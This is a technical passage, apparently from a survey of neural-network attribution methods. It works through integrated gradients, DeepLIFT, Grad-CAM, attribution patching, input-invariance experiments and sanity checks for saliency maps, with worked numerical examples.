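Sundararajan and colleagues began with two properties that they thought any attribution method should have. The first, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the reference differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. The gradient can fail this test because of saturation.

The second property, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training may arrive by chance at any of several weight settings that produce the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which. Gradients are implementation invariant because they depend only on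 the function.

Integrated gradients combines the two properties by averaging the gradient over every point on the straight line from the reference x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ, taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1 to m

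When integrated gradients uses a black reference, the points on the line between the reference and the photograph are dimmed copies of the photograph. Each one needs its own backward pass. With a single step and a reference of zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

In the one-ReLU network, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) passes through the points (3α, α). The ReLU receives 5α − 1 there, so it is off for the first fifth of the line and on for the rest. The average derivatives are 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and 0.8 × −3 = −2.4, which gives contributions of 14.4 and −2.4.

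These add up to 12, the whole change in the score. Completeness always holds for the exact integral, because the method adds up the change in the output along the line. We can therefore check the approximation by comparing the sum of the contributions with the change in the score. With four steps, all four points would lie where the ReLU is on, and the contributions would be 18 and −3. They add up to 15 instead of 12, so four steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system.

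"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or one made of noise. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" becomes zero. If that photograph were the reference, the map could contain traces of the microscope.

Any smooth path from the reference to the input, straight or curved, gives attributions that satisfy both properties and completeness, as long as each feature moves in only one direction along it. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. But they acknowledge that averages over several paths can satisfy the same requirements. Shapley values, for example, average over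 all the paths that switch the features one at a time.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for the minimum of two numbers. With a reference of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the input values. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. The choice can matter in practice, as the missed motifs in the DNA test showed.

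### One chain rule with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues put these methods into a common form. They start from the ordinary derivative as a sum over paths, each contributing the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) at its nonlinear units. Replacing f′ with another function g gives a modified derivative:

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the weights × product of the slopes g(z))

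The table gives g for each method, along with the results for the one-ReLU network. A superscript zero marks a value at the reference, which is zero for both inputs.

| Method | Slope g at each nonlinear unit | Multiplied by | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | f′(z) | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | xᵢ | 18 | −3 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon rule | f(z) / z | xᵢ | 18 | −3 |
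| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ | 14.4 | −2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the complete derivative averaged along the line | xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ | 14.4 | −2.4 |

On the graph of f, gradient × input uses the slope of the tangent at z, the epsilon rule uses the slope of the line from the origin to the point at z, and Rescale uses the slope of the line from the reference point to the point at z.

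The slope of the line from the origin, f(z)/z, becomes very large near z = 0 when f(0) isn't zero. For example, a sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when z is 0.01, so f(z)/z is about 50, while the curve's true slope there is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU that is also positive at zero). The scores were concentrated on a few pixels.

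Guided backpropagation doesn't fit into the table, because its factor at a ReLU doesn't depend on z alone. Ancona and colleagues left it out because it applies only to ReLU networks.

### When the methods agree

In a linear model, the slope each method uses for the activation function is 1, so all the methods that multiply by the input agree if the reference is zero. The epsilon rule also agrees with Rescale in nonlinear networks when the reference is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0. Under these conditions, z⁰ and f(z⁰) are zero at every unit, so the Rescale slope reduces to f(z)/z. The agreement holds for tanh units as well as ReLUs.

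If the network has only ReLUs and no biases, gradient × input and integrated gradients also give the same attributions as them. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that integrated gradients equals gradient × input for a broader class of networks, in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Dimming the image then changes the strength of every signal but doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the line from black to the photograph, and integrated gradients needs only one backward pass instead of hundreds.

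For example, if the one-ReLU network has no bias, the ReLU receives 5, the score is 15, and all four methods give 18 and −3. Extreme saturation is also impossible in a ReLU network without biases, because the products of inputs and gradients add up to the score and so can't all be zero unless the score is. The saturated example that motivated DeepLIFT depends on its constants. But most image classifiers have biases, so their maps generally differ between methods.

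Rescale and integrated gradients agree under weaker conditions. Suppose that a network has one hidden layer, with weights wⱼᵢ into the hidden units and vⱼ from them to the score. Biases are allowed. The derivative of the score is

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ · wⱼᵢ · f′(zⱼ)

As the input moves steadily from the reference to its actual value, each zⱼ also moves steadily from zⱼ⁰ to zⱼ, because it is a weighted sum of the inputs. The average of f′ over this range is the total rise of f divided by the length of the range:

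average of f′ = (f(zⱼ) − f(zⱼ⁰)) / (zⱼ − zⱼ⁰)

This is the slope used by DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Both methods then multiply it by the same weights and the same difference from the reference, so their scores are identical.

The argument breaks down with a second hidden layer. A unit in that layer receives outputs from other nonlinear units, so its input may speed up, slow down or even reverse along the way. Two networks from Sundararajan and colleagues' paper illustrate this:

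- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks compute the same function. Their inner values differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both then output zero. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the output is 1, and with a reference of zero the attributions are:

| Method | Network A: x₁, x₂ | Network B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
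| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In network A, the inner ReLUs stay on along the whole line, so the network behaves like one with a single hidden layer and the methods agree. In network B, the outer ReLU's input starts at 0, falls to −1/3 while the inner ReLU for x₁ is off, and then rises to 1. This input is positive only on the second half of the line, so the outer ReLU's average slope is 0.5. Rescale uses only the two ends of the line, between which the ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, so its slope is 1.

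Using the correct average slope for each ReLU wouldn't solve the problem either. The inner ReLU for x₁ is on for two-thirds of the line and the outer one for half of it, so the product of their average slopes is 1/3. But the inner ReLU is on whenever the outer one is, so both are on for half of the line and the average product of their slopes is 1/2. A single backward pass can compute only the product of the averages, which generally differs from the average of the product.

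Sundararajan and colleagues conclude from networks A and B that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation both violate implementation invariance. For relevance propagation, whether this is true depends on whether the divisors include the biases. If they don't, the attributions equal Rescale's and differ between A and B. If they do and ε is negligible, the epsilon rule equals gradient × input, which gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

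Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale and integrated gradients usually agreed closely in practice, except in networks that multiply units together. For other networks, they regard Rescale as a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of continuing to the pixels. It explains a class score in terms of that layer's feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise because its units respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, but still have positions in the image, information that the fully connected layers discard.

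The method first averages the derivatives of the class score y_c over all Z positions in each feature map Aᵏ. This gives one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L_c = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to a dog's muzzle and another to a cat's stripes, with weights for "dog" of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 2 where the muzzle map has the value 4 and the stripe map 0. If the values are instead 0 and 3, the sum is −3, which the ReLU changes to 0. The "dog" map therefore marks only the dog. Without the final ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the class less accurately.

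Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only if the network averages each feature map into a single number and computes the class scores from these averages with one linear layer. CAM uses that layer's weights in place of αₖ. In such a network, the derivative of a class score at every position in a feature map is the map's weight for that class divided by the number of positions, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from its scale. Grad-CAM also works on other networks, where CAM would require changing the architecture and retraining.

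Grad-CAM also resembles gradient × input applied to a hidden layer, but it averages the gradient over positions before multiplying, which can lose information. If a feature map has derivatives of 2 in one place and −2 in another, its weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the heatmap, even if it responds strongly in the first place and hardly at all in the second.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has low spatial resolution. In VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and enlarging the map only smooths the edges between blocks. Earlier layers give finer maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these distinguish much less clearly between classes.

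Coarse maps are good enough to locate objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region in each Grad-CAM map of VGG-16 and got a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% on ImageNet, compared with 51.5% for input gradients with colour segmentation on the same network. This test has the same limitation as Simonyan and colleagues'.

Grad-CAM's weights are gradients, so saturation affects them too. Jung and Oh (2021) propose a replacement, LIFT-CAM, in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*. LIFT-CAM weights each feature map by the sum of its values' contributions, computed with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule relative to a reference of zero. This takes one backward pass, whereas removing each feature map in turn takes one forward pass per map. The weights equal the exact Shapley values of the feature maps if the part of the network after them is linear, as in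 the ResNet family.

However, LIFT-CAM differs from Grad-CAM in more than its treatment of saturation, since the two methods give different maps even when the final stage is linear and can't saturate. Grad-CAM weights a feature map by its effect per unit of activity, while LIFT-CAM weights it by its total contribution, which also depends on how active the map is. LIFT-CAM therefore counts a map's activity twice, once in the weight and once in the weighted sum.

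### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map may show that the network found a "tiger cat" in the right place without showing which details made it a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by enlarging the map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map G:

Guided Grad-CAM = enlarge(L_c) × G

For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog next to it. Replacing guided backpropagation with DeconvNet gave similar pictures with more artefacts.

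Grad-CAM's coarse map depends on the class, but the fine detail in the product comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly changes with the class. Visible stripes therefore don't establish that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat. The coarse maps for two breeds of cat might cover the same animal, and the two products would then show nearly the same stripes. Where guided backpropagation's masks leave a zero, the product is also zero, however strongly Grad-CAM highlights the region.

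### Attribution patching in language models

The same rules now serve to find which internal components of a language model produce a behaviour. The direct test, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt but replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, then measures the change in the output. This takes a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass:

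estimated change = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation, L is a measure of the output, and the derivative comes from the original run. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use the same product with the opposite sign and call it input × gradient. The second prompt supplies the reference.

Attribution patching therefore has the saturation problem too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that if the gradient is close to zero at the original activation, the estimate is small even when the component matters a lot. It describes integrated gradients as a remedy, with gradients accumulated along the line between the two inputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead estimates the largest part of the error, a quadratic term, from the curvature of the output. The error may also be concentrated in a few components. In a test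 on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of it.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. Its rules treat attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants. For smooth activation functions, they use the slope f(z)/z, as in the epsilon rule. Where the model multiplies two signals, they halve the relevance to avoid counting it twice.

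They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the outputs of the fully connected blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. This gap was especially large and came from one simple task and an old model, but relevance patching also did better across the eight models they tested. In a separate test on a small model, it was as faithful as integrated gradients and required less computation.

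## What the methods highlight on the same input

A network with five inputs and four ReLUs is small enough to work out every map by hand:

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₃ − 1) − 3·ReLU(x₄) + ReLU(x₅ − 1)

Suppose S is the score for "dog" and each input is the strength of one thing in the picture. A face (x₁) or a tail (x₂) at full strength is enough for the first point. A collar (x₃) and a leash (x₅) each count in favour of "dog" once their strength exceeds 1, and a ball (x₄) counts against it. The picture has the values (1, 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the face and tail are at full strength and the leash is too faint to count. If the reference is zero for every input, the score is 0 at the reference and 0.5 for this picture.

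| Method | Face x₁ | Tail x₂ | Collar x₃ | Ball x₄ | Leash x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, absolute value | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) and integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

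DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same values because the network has only one hidden layer. RevealCancel also gives these values because no ReLU here receives both a positive and a negative change.

### Why the rows differ

Only DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the face and tail any credit. This part of the score comes from the saturated network in the discussion of DeepLIFT, where the gradient, guided backpropagation and occlusion all give both inputs zero. Gradient × input also gives zero because the gradient is zero. DeconvNet can pass a signal back through the shared ReLU even when it is off, but it drops negative signals, and the signal there is −1, so it gives zero too. The ReLU is on for the first half of the line from the reference, so integrated gradients gives each input half a point, as DeepLIFT does.

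The same disagreement appears on real images. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with single-pixel occlusion on a handwritten 0, classified by a convolutional network with sigmoid units. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of the digit, but occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in each method's order of importance, the occlusion order changed the network's output faster at first, but the integrated gradients order had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the centre matters much, but many of them together do.

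Every method highlights the collar, but with scores of 1, 2 or 3. The gradient and the two methods with altered ReLU rules return the slope, 2. Gradient × input multiplies this slope by the full strength of 1.5 and gets 3, although the first 1.0 of that strength has no effect. DeepLIFT multiplies the same 1.5 by the average slope over the whole range, 2/3, and gets 1. Occlusion also gives 1, because removing the collar lowers the score by 1.

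The ball has the largest absolute gradient in the picture, but a map of absolute gradients doesn't show that the ball lowers the "dog" score. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give the ball a value of zero, because they discard negative backward signals and the signal at its ReLU is −3. The remaining methods keep the sign and all give −1.5, because this ReLU has no threshold and no other input, so its slope is constant from the reference to the actual input.

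Only DeconvNet marks the leash. The leash's ReLU is off, but DeconvNet still passes back the +1 signal arriving from the score. The resulting value measures neither sensitivity nor contribution, because the score would stay the same if the leash were changed slightly or removed.

The totals also differ. The DeepLIFT scores add up to 0.5, the actual change. The gradient × input scores add up to 1.5, three times the actual change, and the occlusion scores add up to −0.5, which would suggest that the picture as a whole counts against "dog".

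### From five numbers to a picture

In an image classifier, each pixel feeds many units. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a typical pixel falls under about 12 positions of each of the 96 first-layer filters, so it feeds nearly 1,200 units. The pixel's derivative is the sum of the signals from all of them, some positive and some negative. The next pixel is multiplied by different weights, so its derivative can have a different size and the opposite sign. Taking absolute values turns both into bright points, and the gradient map looks like scattered dots that are only roughly concentrated on the object.

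Some of this scatter differs from one trained network to the next. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, 2023) compares the gradients of individual ResNet-18 classifiers with the mean gradient of 50 such classifiers for the same image, and treats part of the scatter as noise from the random starting weights.

A guided backpropagation map looks more like a drawing of the object's outlines, because the method partly reconstructs the edges in the image. The five-input example is misleading here because it gives the ball a score of zero. In a deep network, the ball's edges reach the "dog" score by many routes, some of which carry only positive signals, so the map would usually show the ball's outline too, with nothing to distinguish it from the dog's.

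DeepLIFT maps normally use two colours. In this picture, the face, tail and collar would be red for positive contributions and the ball blue for a negative one. The maps are easiest to read on digits, where strokes stand out from an empty background. On photographs they can be nearly as grainy as gradient maps. On Inception V3, a deep ImageNet classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient × input all often gave contributions the wrong sign, and that their maps varied much more from pixel to pixel than occlusion maps did.

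### Multiplying by the input

Multiplying the gradient by the input reverses the ranking of the two visible inputs. The ball has the larger gradient (3 against 2), but the collar's input is three times as strong, so the collar gets the larger score. Shrikumar and colleagues say the product is often preferable to the gradient alone because it uses the input's sign and strength.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the saliency map resemble the image. Two pixels with the same derivative but brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1 get scores that differ by a factor of nine. Even if the derivatives were pure noise, the map for a white digit on black would show a speckled digit on an empty background. A recognisable shape in such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network used that shape.

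The effect is most extreme for black pixels when their encoded value and the reference are both 0. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients multiply an average slope by the pixel's difference from its reference, so they assign these pixels zero attribution. Occlusion with a black patch also misses them, because covering a black pixel with black changes nothing.

DeepLIFT can miss the most important evidence in an image when that evidence matches the reference. Suppose the network has a sixth input for the dog's dark nose and adds 2·ReLU(1 − x₆) to the score. A black nose (x₆ = 0) adds 2 points. The derivative there is −2, so an input-gradient map would highlight the nose. But the score for an all-black reference image already includes those 2 points, so DeepLIFT gives the nose a score of zero. With a white reference (x₆ = 1), the nose would receive the full 2 points.

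*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an interactive article from 2020, examines the assumptions behind different references, or baselines. It treats the baseline as a setting the user has to choose, and connects that choice to what it means for a feature to be missing. One proposal is to replace each pixel with the colour furthest from it, so that no pixel can match its reference. Tan (2022) points out in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that this reference still contains the outlines of the original object. Tan tested several references on a fully connected digit classifier by replacing the pixels that had positive scores and measuring how much less certain the network became. The furthest-colour reference scored 0.131 on average, compared with 0.272 for zero and 0.010 for a random map. The test favours the reference Tan designed it around, which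 is the input that makes the network least certain, but this doesn't explain the gap between the furthest-colour and zero references.

Pixels that score zero because of the reference can also distort comparisons between maps. These pixels match in any two maps made with the same reference, so Sundararajan and Taly (2018) object to similarity measures that include them.

### Adding a constant to every input

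The value zero plays a special role in these methods, so the way an image is encoded can change its saliency map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with two networks that make identical predictions.

They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 (stroke). They then built a second network for the same digits with a constant m added to every image. A first-layer unit of the original network computes w·x + b. The second network has the same weights, but its first-layer biases are b − w·m, which gives

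w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Every later value is therefore the same, and both networks were 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues used m = −1, so the background became −1 and the strokes became 0. They argued that a reliable method should give the same map for both networks, a requirement they called input invariance.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because they depend only on the weights and on which units are active. Gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero reference gave different maps for the original and shifted images. Integrated gradients with a black reference passed, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value, which moved from 0 to −1 with the images. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

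They didn't test DeepLIFT, but the five-input example shows what it would do. Subtracting 1 from every input gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and adjusting the constants inside the ReLUs keeps the score at 0.5.

| Method | Original inputs | Every input lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, with sign | 0, 0, 2, −3, 0 | 0, 0, 2, −3, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
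| Gradient × input | 0, 0, 3, −1.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1.5, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, reference stays at 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −1.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1.5, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, reference moves to −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −1.5, 0 |

In the new encoding, the ball changes from evidence against "dog" to evidence for it, because zero now stands for a ball of strength 1, and a ball of strength 0.5 lowers the "dog" score less. The face and tail lose their credit because zero now stands for their full strength.

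Kindermans and colleagues then made the shift vary from pixel to pixel. With a pattern of checkered boxes as m, integrated gradients failed even with the black reference, because a uniformly black image no longer corresponds to the original empty background. They could also choose the map in advance. To make gradient × input produce a drawing s, one solves (x + m) × gradient = s for each pixel:

m = s / gradient − x

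Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the shift and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either reference. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from the covariance of the data, was unaffected. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but the researchers doubt that anyone would notice a similar distortion in the explanation of a speech or text model.

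### Should the reference shift too?

Tan replies that the comparison was unfair because the black reference was shifted with the images but the zero reference was not. Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5, shifted the zero reference by the same amount, and got the original map back. In Kindermans and colleagues' version, a zero reference is an all-black image for the first network and an all-white image for the second, so the two maps compare the input with different references and should differ.

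*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) listed this principle before the experiment was done, under the name affine scale invariance. It says that a variable's attribution should not depend on its units or zero point. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate it with a model that takes a temperature as input. Suppose the model's output is twice the temperature in Celsius. At 20 °C, with a reference of 0 °C, the temperature contributes 40. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68, the reference is 32 and the slope is 2/1.8, so the contribution is again 40. Keeping the number 0 as the reference would give 75.6, because 0 °F is much colder than 0 °C. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) makes the same point, that attributions stay the same if the input and the baseline are the same absolute temperatures.

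The temperature example also shows that plain gradients pass only half of this test, since their value is 2 per degree Celsius but 1.11 per degree Fahrenheit. Rescaling all pixels equally would leave the pattern of a gradient map unchanged, but rescaling one colour more than the others could change which colour has the largest derivative, and so alter Simonyan and colleagues' maps. Kindermans and colleagues only shifted the inputs, which leaves gradients unchanged.

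Tan reports that moving the reference did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because if the biases absorb the shift exactly, every point on the line from the shifted reference to the shifted image has the same gradient as the matching point on the original line, so the maps must be identical. Tan's explanation relies on how the network's uncertainty varies across images of one uniform brightness, but a reference with a cross added isn't one. The biases may not have absorbed the shift exactly. In a convolutional layer, for example, each filter uses the same bias at every position, so the bias can't cancel a shift that varies across the image.

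The reply works for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, whose users can set the reference. Gradient × input and the epsilon rule always use zero as the reference, so their maps depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the failures, but not for every possible transformation. Anyone using a zero reference should therefore check what zero represents in the network's input encoding.

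### The properties side by side

The table below compares the methods on the properties that matter most when choosing between them. The class specificity entries for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are based on experiments by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues. For integrated gradients, Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the number of forward and backward passes as the number of steps times the number of examples. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, which covers the versions for hidden layers, gives a default of 50 steps, so explaining 1,000 images takes 50,000 forward and backward passes.

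| Method | Sign | Class specificity | Reference | Under saturation | Supported networks | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Signed, but Simonyan and colleagues' maps discard the sign | Changes with the class | None | Zero | Any differentiable network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeconvNet | Unreliable, because it drops negative signals | Hardly changes with the class | None | Zero in the example; can also mark inactive units | ReLU networks, preferably with max pooling | 1 forward, 1 backward |
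| Guided backpropagation | Unreliable, because it drops negative signals | Hardly changes with the class | None | Zero | ReLU networks | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | Signed | Changes with the class | Zero, built in | Zero | Any differentiable network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Signed | Changes with the class | Chosen by the user | Shares the credit | Networks with a rule for every operation; products need a special rule | 2 forward, 1 backward for one reference |
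| Integrated gradients | Signed | Changes with the class | Chosen by the user | Shares the credit | Any differentiable network | 1 forward and 1 backward per step |
| Occlusion | Signed | Changes with the class | Chosen by the user, as the replacement value | Zero, unless one removes the redundant features together | Any model | 1 forward per patch, plus 1 |

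## Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in a photograph. It uses no network or training, but its output can look much like a guided backpropagation map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warn that people may accept such a picture as an explanation because it matches what they expected the network to use. They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail. Both compare a trained network's map with one from a network of the same design that has lost, or never learned, the connection between images and labels.

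### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces the network's weights with random values. In its best-known form, the researcher randomizes the weights layer by layer, from the output layer down, and compares the new map with the original after each step. If the map hardly changes when the network loses the weights that produce its class scores, the map can't explain those scores.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels. It reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels by memorising the training set, but it could only guess on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned about digits should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

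They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, using MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared the maps with three measures:

- Spearman rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values.
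- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two maps window by window.
- The third measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

They used the last two only for ImageNet. All the measures gave values very close to 0 for a gradient map compared with random noise.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails, because the map stays nearly the same when the upper layers are random |
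| Guided Grad-CAM | Fails, because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation |
| Integrated gradients | Fails the weight test with absolute values, passes with signs |

The result for integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose strokes of equal brightness cover a fifth of a digit's image, the other pixels are zero, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random derivatives. In both products, every stroke pixel has a larger absolute value than every background pixel, so the rank correlation of the absolute values is about 0.98. With the signs kept, the correlation is about 0, because a stroke pixel that is positive in one map is equally likely to be positive or negative in the other. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly showed integrated gradients pass the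 randomization test when the signs are kept. Taking absolute values can mislead in the same way for gradient × input and for DeepLIFT with a zero reference.

Plain gradients can also trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform region, they are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern changes and so does the derivative. The convolutional design is therefore enough to make edges visible in the map, even with a random filter.

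### What a failure and a pass mean

If a method's maps do not depend on what the network has learned, the method is unsuitable for any task that requires this dependence, such as finding out why the network makes a certain mistake. The dependence can be partial, since a map may depend on some layers and not others. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, a network estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation map looked almost identical after they replaced all of the network's weights with random values.

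Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided maps identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. The failure in the upper layers doesn't depend on the bug, since Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with different software. In the early layers, the problem is probably smaller than it looks in the original pictures, since Nie and colleagues' guided map did blur when the first layer was random.

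Passing the two tests proves much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a program could use a network's weights as the starting value for a random-number generator and display the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, so this useless method would pass the weight test perfectly. Input gradients also pass, despite their poor results in the DiffROAR experiments.

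### Why later layers can stop affecting the map

Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods fail the weight test, and they proved why for one group. Methods in this group divide a unit's relevance only among the inputs with positive terms (α = 1 and β = 0 in the relevance propagation rule described earlier), so each step of the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries.

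As a small example of a signal passing through many such matrices, suppose every layer has two units and multiplies the relevance by the same matrix, whose columns are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The table shows how two signals that start out completely different change as they pass through the layers.

| Layers passed | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
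| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.43, 0.57 |

After five layers, the two signals match to two decimal places, so the starting signal has almost no effect on the result. That signal represents everything the upper layers contribute, including the choice of class.

In general, the product C of a long chain of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which all the columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are two fixed lists of numbers. For any signal v,

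C·v = c · (γᵀv)

The bracket is a single number, so v can change only the map's strength or sign, and rescaling the map for display removes any difference in strength. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the convergence is never perfect. Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each filter mixes only neighbouring positions. With 1-by-1 filters, the signals align only within each position. But in ResNet-50 the last convolutional maps are only 7 by 7, so a few 3-by-3 filters are enough to mix the whole image.

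Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10. Even in the six-layer network, two random signals had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 under the positive-only rule. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable. The more common setting, α = 2 and β = −1, also converged, although the theorem doesn't cover it because its matrices can contain negative entries. A more extreme setting, α = 5 and β = −4, converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps.

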